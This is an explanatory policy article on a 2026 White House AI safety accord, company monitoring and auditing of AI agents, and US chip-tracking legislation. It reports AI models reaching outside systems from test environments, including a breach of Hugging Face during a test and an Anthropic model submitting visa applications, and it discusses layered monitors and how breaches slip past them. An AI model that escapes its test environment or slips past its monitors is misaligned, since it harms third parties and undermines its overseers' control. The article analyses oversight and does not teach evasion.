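An AI company usually holds the only full record of what its agents do inside its own systems. Everyone else has to trust the company or someone who has checked its work. In September 2026, the US government signed a voluntary accord with six companies. The companies promised to monitor their own models and to let outsiders assess the monitoring.

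### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia, and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

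Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
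2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's wording on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached outside systems from test environments. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of the other things in the accord, or had promised to.

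The accord states no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which usually handles companies that break their promises to consumers. He also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of making the four steps law later.

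A company that broke its promises might still be sued. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its models' breach of Hugging Face in July. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports.

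The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published some that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It then told AI companies to report such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

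| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

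The auditor may therefore arrive a month before the company has any standards to audit. That could be useful if the company lets the auditor criticise a draft. But as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committee could hold its first review without an auditor's report.

A larger problem is that each company sets its own minimum standards. Suppose one company requires its monitor to catch half of the breaches that staff plant as a test, and another requires 95%. An auditor could truthfully report that both had met their standards. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. This might close the gap, but the companies would still be writing the rules themselves.

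### How a company watches its own agents

A frontier developer may have thousands of agents writing code and running experiments at once, too many for people to follow. Developers usually have another model read the record of what the agents did, compare their actions with their instructions, and flag anything suspicious for staff to review. For example, an agent told to speed up a database might copy a file of passwords. The monitor flags this, and an engineer checks the log. If the agent needed one of the passwords for the job, the flag was a false alarm. Otherwise the engineer can stop the agent and find out what else it did.

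In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers that come before any human response: probes of a model's internal activity, a model that acts as reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, a recent flagship. Covering tests and training matters because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test, when the models had no customers who could have noticed a problem. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring of training and internal use alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

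Layers make monitoring affordable because a cheap check can screen every session and pass only a small share to more expensive checks and to people. But a breach reaches a person only if every layer flags it. If each of three layers flags 90% of the real breaches it receives, the chain catches only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a company can monitor every session and still miss breaches. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that staff from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found gaps when they tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August.

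There is still a good case for letting companies monitor their own AI. They have the logs, the unreleased models and the internal activity that a probe reads, and they would be reluctant to send any of it to an outsider who might leak it. They can also pause an agent within seconds of an alert, whereas the EU's AI Office has to send a formal request and wait for the answer. Their engineers know what the company's agents normally do, so they are more likely to tell an odd but harmless action from a dangerous one. Trump made a cruder version of this argument when he told reporters that frontier models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily.

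Internal checks can also affect products. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the accord. A company has its own reasons to stop an agent that might delete its data or expose it to lawsuits.

A company has less reason to enforce rules on its own AI when the harm would fall on someone else, or when stopping would delay a launch. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the company ignored them. If so, better detection might not have helped, because people inside the company had already seen the danger. The same managers can set the monitor's threshold, read its alerts and decide how to respond. An external auditor is most useful as a check on those decisions.

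### Banning users

AI companies also monitor their customers and can penalize them. Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban users who break rules that it wrote and can change. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) that Anthropic had recently added a rule against abusing Claude or treating it cruelly.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July. 新智元 took the appeal and reversal figures for that period from the same update. For the second half of 2025, the ban figure comes from the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting*, and the appeal and reversal figures come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, which quotes that edition. The figures for the second half of 2024 come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The last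 two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Anthropic reversed at least 42,000 of its bans in six months, so its system makes many mistakes, unless many of the reversals were acts of leniency. Its error rate is much harder to estimate. If all the other bans were correct, the rate was about 0.4%. If bans that were not appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million bans were wrong.

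The first figure is probably too low, because some innocent people give up and open an account with a competitor. The second may be too high, because spammers who open thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal for each one. Reviewers can also reject valid appeals, so neither figure is a firm limit.

新智元 concluded from the low success rate that appeals were close to useless and that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss one offender. That may be true, but an accurate system would also produce a low success rate, because most people who appealed would have broken the rules. The jump from 3.3% to 10.6% may have happened because detection became less accurate, reviewers became more generous, or Anthropic started banning a different kind of user.

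Better evidence would need a reviewer with no stake in the answer. In Michigan, independent judges heard the appeals against MiDAS, and they upheld so few of its fraud findings that the fault was obvious. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company's Safeguards team designs the detection software and also looks into appeals. About one in 29 of Anthropic's bans leads to an appeal, compared with about one in 14 cases in Michigan.

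An outside reviewer could estimate how often bans are wrong by checking a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If 50 out of 1,000 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%, or roughly 400,000 to 750,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. Checking the sample would take 250 hours at 15 minutes per ban. The reviewer would have to read private conversations, though, and some users might object to that more than to the risk of a mistaken ban.

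The sample would also need to separate bans by reason. Anthropic may ban people for repeated misuse, for breaking its terms of service, or for signing up from a country it does not serve. A program can check a location fairly easily, but deciding whether a question about a virus comes from a student or a would-be attacker takes judgment. A single error rate would hide that difference in difficulty, and would count a mistaken ban on a hobbyist the same as one that cuts off a whole organisation. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* cites reports of whole organisations losing access.

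The accord probably won't change any of this, because its four commitments cover how models behave and leave out how customers are treated.

### How independent a hired auditor can be

The accord requires the external auditor to be independent, but the company hires the auditor and presumably pays the bill. The company can choose a firm it expects to be lenient. An auditor who hopes to keep the contract also has a reason to phrase bad news gently, especially in such a small market. If a firm audits three of the six signatories for similar fees, losing one of them costs it a third of its income from those audits.

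Auditors of company accounts have long faced the same conflict of interest, and US law now requires a public body to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In September California became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International. Standards make it harder for a company to seek out an easy test. AI companies could go further by paying into a common fund and letting a third party assign the auditors, although they would probably resist sharing their secrets with an auditor they had not chosen.

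Even an honest auditor depends on what the company provides. If an auditor finds nothing wrong in 500 logs that the company chose, this means very little. It means considerably more if the auditor picked the logs at random from a complete list of the company's agents, but the auditor then has to check that the list is complete. That can seldom be confirmed from documents alone, so the auditor also needs to talk to engineers, who may know that one research team has been running its agents outside the monitored system for months.

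Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board. The committee could be quite effective, since directors, unlike an outside auditor, can overrule managers. But the directors also have to look after the company's commercial interests, and none of the four commitments requires the company to show the findings to the government or the public. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

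Publishing a detailed list of gaps in a monitoring system would help people evade it. METR and Redwood's full report went to OpenAI's research and security staff, and the public got a shorter account. That seems a sensible way to handle security flaws, provided the evaluator, not the company, decides what the shorter account contains. An audit contract could give the company 60 days to fix a fault and then let the auditor publish its conclusions. Without such a clause, a company could keep a critical report to itself.

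### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company and the researchers gave conflicting accounts, and Associated Press (2026) covered both in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

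The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. A company that builds dangerous technology needs rules on confidential information, and a well-meaning employee can break them. The company could also apply such rules more strictly to people whose disclosures embarrass it.

The dispute matters for auditing even if OpenAI dismissed the three for good reasons and had no wish to silence anybody. An engineer who reads about it may decide that it is safest to answer an outsider's questions briefly. The auditor would then learn less, and might never know what it had missed.

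Companies could reduce the problem by setting the rules before an audit starts. The rules could list which staff may speak to the auditor and what kinds of information they may share, and allow private interviews. They could also require the company to notify the board committee before disciplining any of those staff over something they told the auditor. Managers could still punish a real leak, but they would have to justify the punishment to someone outside the chain of command.

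### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft law in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The table compares this with the two arrangements the accord relies on.

| | Company monitors alone | Company hires an external auditor | Government evaluators work inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Managers | Managers or the board | The government |
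| What the checker can see | Potentially everything | Whatever the contract allows and staff disclose | Whatever the law allows and staff disclose |
| Who receives the findings | Managers | A committee of the board | The government |
| Who can act on them | Managers | Managers or the board | The regulator, within its legal powers |
| What one more developer costs | Mostly computing, plus staff to review alerts | Another audit | Another team of officials |

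Government evaluators would have the strongest position if a company refused to cooperate, because the company could not replace them with a friendlier firm. They would also see problems earlier than a regulator who relies on reports. The EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, and an official stationed at OpenAI would have had a fair chance of hearing about it sooner.

The arrangement has weaknesses too. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and the government would be competing for them with the companies it inspects. Officials who spend years in a company's offices may come to see things as its staff do, or hope to work there later, which is a common way for regulators to be captured. They also answer to politicians, who could tell them not to examine a company they wanted to protect, or use them to harass one they disliked. The Straits Times reports that some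 of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, came from AI executives and investors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million.

Officials could not replace the company's own monitoring, because they could not read millions of sessions or respond to an alert in seconds. They would probably rely on the company's monitor for the daily work and test whether it catches planted breaches and whether managers act on its alerts. An external auditor would do much the same, so the important differences are who is told about any failures and what they can do about them.

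### The three bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is one of three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

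Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably leave more to the regulator's judgment in each case. That discretion suits a field where a standard can be out of date within a year, but it makes it harder for companies to know in advance what they have to do, or to show afterwards that the regulator treated them unfairly.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is a much firmer check than the accord, under which the company decides whether a worrying audit should delay a release. However, a rule about releases does little about harm that occurs earlier, such as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

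The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, goes further than the other two. Besides putting evaluators inside companies, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a clearer claim for its losses, and developers would have a financial reason to improve their monitoring even where officials weren't checking. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

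Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, when the accord's auditors should have been at work for well over a year. Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind, and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked.

Khanna's suggestion would be easier to carry out than any of the three bills. The six companies have already agreed to hire auditors, so a short law could require those auditors to send their findings to a federal agency as well as to the board. The companies would still choose and pay the auditors. The agency would need enough experts to understand the reports, but it wouldn't have to write them itself.

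## Tracking AI chips across borders: the US Chip Security Act

Bills to regulate frontier AI are still far from becoming law, but Congress is close to requiring checks on the chips that frontier AI runs on. Under the Chip Security Act, companies that export advanced AI chips would need a reliable way to tell whether the chips have ended up in China or another country that US export controls exclude. They could send inspectors to count the chips, or use software that sends each chip a signal and times the reply.

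### How restricted chips reach China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

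Such estimates are very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. For example, if the known schemes involved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling still hidden, but 500,000 with 90% hidden.

Long resale chains make smuggling easier. US companies design most of the AI chips that other countries buy, but factories outside the United States make them. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each seller may know only the next buyer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. *Covert Compute* (Kondi,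 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace routes into China that included purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, now accepts that smuggling happens. In May the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* criticised Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for saying there was no evidence that anyone was evading the controls. On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang said Nvidia itself had complied with the law.

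To enforce export controls, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional visits to buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can show where the crate went, but it is little help if somebody resells the servers a year later.

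### What the bill requires and where it stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By July the Senate's version was expected to include it, as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

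The text of the 2027 defence bill came out on 8 December and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill. Negotiators had softened another chip measure, so the tracking rules may also differ from earlier drafts. The details below come from the version Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

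The amendment would require every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, this need not be part of the chip. It could be

- a regular inspection or stocktake at the buyer's site;
- a regular statement from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still has all its chips;
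- ping-based location verification, which times a signal to the chip and back; or
- another method that Commerce accepts.

The second option would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. The company would have to certify that it keeps secure and continuous control of the chips, but it would largely be vouching for itself.

Supporters disagree about who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation believes companies would, while Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, says the Commerce Department would. The June text supports Rehman, because it lets Commerce require different methods for different regions and companies. For example, Commerce could accept a signed statement from Microsoft for a data centre in Sweden and demand pings from a new reseller in Malaysia. It could also leave the choice to companies.

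| Time after the bill becomes law | What Commerce does |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the methods it plans to require |
| 270 days | Publishes draft regulations |
| 1 year | Issues the final rule and starts requiring a mechanism |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assesses whether the mechanisms need improving |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require better ones |

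The bill has become weaker over successive drafts. The first, in May 2025, gave Commerce 180 days to require a mechanism, a deadline later extended to a year. The committee's text of March 2026 required Commerce to make companies report any chip whose location they could not confirm, while the June text says only that the rule "may" include this duty. Commerce could also waive any of the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and two further conditions were met. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, fears that better mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the law passes.

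### How a ping shows where a chip is

Ping-based location verification uses trusted servers in known places, called landmarks. Suppose a company has registered a chip at a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. Because the number is new, nobody can pass off a recording of an old reply.
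3. The landmark checks that the signature belongs to that chip and records how long the exchange took.
4. Software turns the time into a maximum distance and compares it with the registered location.
5. Other landmarks can repeat the test to narrow down the area.

Advanced AI chips already contain a suitable key, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a software update could be enough to add the rest of what a location check needs. This matters legally because the June amendment does not direct Commerce to mandate any location check that needs new hardware.

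Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre. For a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the chip can therefore be no further away than

200 × t / 2 km.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. The true distance is usually well below the limit, since cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

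A late reply does not prove that the chip is far away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is within 4,000 km of the landmark, so it could be in Shanghai, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. The landmark can send many pings and keep only the fastest reply, which removes most random delays but not the delay from a permanently slow connection.

The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out China by timing alone only if the chip replied within about 1.5 milliseconds. A chip that took half a millisecond to sign would use up a third of that.

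*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares this method with satellite positioning. GPS is much more precise but easier to fake. With this method, a smuggler can delay a ping but can't make the signal travel faster than light. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which would allow another device to answer in its place. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

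Most smugglers would probably find it easier to disconnect the chips from the landmark. An unanswered ping would then be the most common sign of smuggling, but it would also have innocent causes, such as a firewall, a repair or a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. An exporter or regulator should therefore respond by calling the owner and, if necessary, sending an inspector, rather than assuming guilt, as Michigan's benefits agency did when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

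### The CSET study

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of locating exported chips in their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*. They considered five categories of method, including geolocation, which has three main types. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the findings in the interview with Tavenner.

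| Method | How it works | Met all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware away for checking | No |
| Video inspection | An inspector checks the chips remotely by video | No |
| Inventory management tool | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellite signals give the position | No |
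| Geolocation by network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest its position | No |
| Geolocation by ping | A trusted server times the chip's reply | Yes |

All the methods that failed were insufficiently secure, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The CSET team recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security at first let companies use any method that met all four criteria. That would be stricter than the June amendment, which would let some companies simply state that they still had their chips.

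The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each of the two methods that passed would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspection did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

This strongly supports using pings rather than inspections as a first check, but it doesn't show that pings would find most smuggled chips. Suppose pings cost $2 million a year and found 5,000 diverted chips, while inspections cost $20 million and found 20,000. Pings would cost less per chip found ($400 rather than $1,000), but inspections would find four times as many chips. A government might well think the extra chips worth the money, since each can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Feldgoise recommended keeping inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious pings.

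Feldgoise accepted that pings have serious limitations. They would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them, but nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. Feldgoise thought no method of enforcement could stop smuggling completely, so the aim should be to find and break up large smuggling rings. An imperfect check can help with this because a ring that moved 8,000 chips would have to fake or block the responses of all 8,000, and it would be easy to notice if a whole data centre stopped responding.

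Adding another country would be fairly cheap if it had a suitable landmark nearby. IAPS put the cost of such a scheme at under $1 million. The work of following up alerts is less predictable. If 2 million exported chips answered pings and 1% failed the check on a given day, that would produce 20,000 alerts. Many would come from the same few sites, though, so one call to an engineer about a faulty firewall might explain thousands of them. Transformer describes the Bureau's resources as extremely constrained, so even a few dozen site visits a week could be too many.

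### Who would control the tracking system

Whoever runs the landmarks decides how often to test each chip, how long to wait for a reply and how many failures to allow before raising an alert. The June amendment calls the landmark "trusted" but leaves the details to Commerce's regulations. Nvidia has the technical knowledge to run the landmarks, but it could lose a large customer by reporting that the customer's chips had disappeared. If Commerce ran them, foreign data centres would have to answer regular messages from the US government. An independent operator would avoid both problems but would still depend on the chip designer.

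That is because the designer controls the keys. A landmark can recognise a chip only if it has a reliable list of the public keys that match the chips' secret keys. The designer also writes the software that answers the pings and can change it with an update. A mistake in an update could make thousands of chips fail the test, and a dishonest designer could make missing chips appear to pass. Commerce could check for this by secretly moving a few of its own chips to unregistered locations and seeing whether it received an alert.

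Both companies and the government could hold the location data. Companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are, as the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* emphasises, but the June amendment also lets Commerce verify locations itself and keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman would make that record compulsory, partly because it could help with treaty inspections later. The record would also give Washington a detailed map of other countries' AI data centres. The amendment applies existing export law's confidentiality rules to the information and tells Commerce to clarify how the scheme would work in countries that restrict sending data abroad.

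When a check failed, the exporter would have a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. If Commerce chose to require reports, the exporter would then have to notify the Bureau, which could open an investigation. The Justice Department could prosecute smugglers within its reach. Without a reporting requirement, the company that sold the chips might be the only one to know about the failed check. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, found that China's long history of smuggling US technology had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

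A wrongly accused buyer might struggle to get a decision reversed. The amendment carries over a section of export law that exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual way of challenging a federal agency in court. The buyer may also never receive a decision to challenge. If a supplier in Singapore quietly stopped selling to a Malaysian start-up after several failed pings, the start-up would have to persuade the supplier that its own network had caused the failures. The amendment provides no compensation for the start-up if the supplier was wrong.

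### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, including Nvidia, opposed the bill. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

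Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. He said the company's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not reply to the magazine's requests for comment. Foster supports the bill and was recalling private conversations, so his account alone is weak evidence. But in December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips were in.

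The two accounts may be compatible. Nvidia can probably make its chips answer a ping, which is what Foster seems to have been asking about. The association may still be right that nobody has tested the system against determined smugglers on millions of chips. The bill would give Commerce 210 days to assess the options and would allow inspections where pings did not work, so doubts about pings are a better reason to test them than to reject the whole bill.

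A more basic objection is that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese developer could rent computing power there over the internet, and every ping would correctly show that the chips had not moved. The December defence bill addresses this problem separately. It would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. Checking those licences would require knowing who the customers were, which pings can't show.

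### The dispute over backdoors

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", as Schneier reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). A backdoor here is a hidden way for an outsider to get into or control a chip.

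Nvidia replied that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund quotes this statement and agrees, arguing that location checks need none of the three. A landmark checks that a particular chip signed a number within a certain time. This doesn't require reading the owner's data, and a well-designed reply from the chip would contain none.

This reply answers the objection to pings, but buyers who install Nvidia's software still have to trust that it does only what Nvidia says, and a later update could make it do more. That was true before anyone proposed tracking, but a law requiring location software would give foreign buyers another reason to suspect American chips. Publishing the code that answers the pings would help if buyers could confirm that their chips were running it.

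### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

A location check leaves the chip working, whereas a kill switch stops it on command and geofencing stops it outside an approved area. The difference matters most when the system makes a mistake. Suppose a ship damages an undersea cable and 10,000 chips in Malaysia respond to pings too slowly. If the chips only report their location, the owner gets a phone call and spends perhaps an afternoon sorting out the problem, but if they shut down automatically, every customer of that data centre loses service until somebody corrects the error. Anyone who stole the authority to send the shutdown command could cause the same outage on purpose.

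IAPS points out that shutting chips down remotely would require mechanisms separate from location verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise treats location verification as a different tool from offline licensing, which uses operating licences that work without an internet connection.

The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch or geofencing, but it is less clear that it would forbid them. The CAIS Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the June text is weaker. It says only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which is different from banning one. The same list of provisions preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, and nothing in it prevents a company from adding a shutdown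 function voluntarily. If Commerce tried to use the bill to demand one, it would face a strong objection, because Congress had plainly signalled that it did not want that. A single sentence prohibiting Commerce from requiring remote shutdown would remove the ambiguity and give foreign buyers a firmer assurance.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. If the chips themselves enforced those licences, the issuer could shut the chips down remotely, unless the design divided that power among several parties. Smugglers could no longer defeat the system by disconnecting the chips, since the chips would stop working when their licences ran out. A legitimate owner would also lose the use of their chips if a renewal failed by mistake.

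## Chips that enforce rules signed by several states

If one government can withhold the licence that keeps a chip running, other countries have good reason not to depend on that chip. A proposal from April 2025, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would let several states share that power. A small security processor next to each AI chip would accept a new rule only if enough of those states had signed it. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned a three-part study of the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and the remaining paper, by Aarne and Petrie, covers the international uses.

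### The enclosure and the guarantee processor

FlexHEG would require data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip to pass through a guarantee processor. This processor could record the chip's work, sign statements about it with a secret key, and stop the chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both the chip and the processor. A developer could use a signed statement to prove, for example, that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number or the model's design.

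Counting operations gets harder when thousands of chips work on one model. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only running totals, chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, though only 3,000 had taken place. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed to the data it receives, and send the list with its results. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

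A developer could also try to hide earlier work by taking a partly trained model out of the system at the limit and feeding it back in as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the processor could accept large amounts of outside data only if somebody had registered a digital fingerprint of the data at least three months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁷ would need ten stages and nine three-month waits, or more than two years. The count may still miss work whose results never leave a chip, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

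The enclosure might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device then wipes its secret keys and can permanently destroy the chip. For verification, visible traces of tampering would be enough, because a state that cheats while pretending to comply has to avoid leaving evidence. Enforcement needs the destructive response, because a state that openly abandons an agreement doesn't need to hide its tampering.

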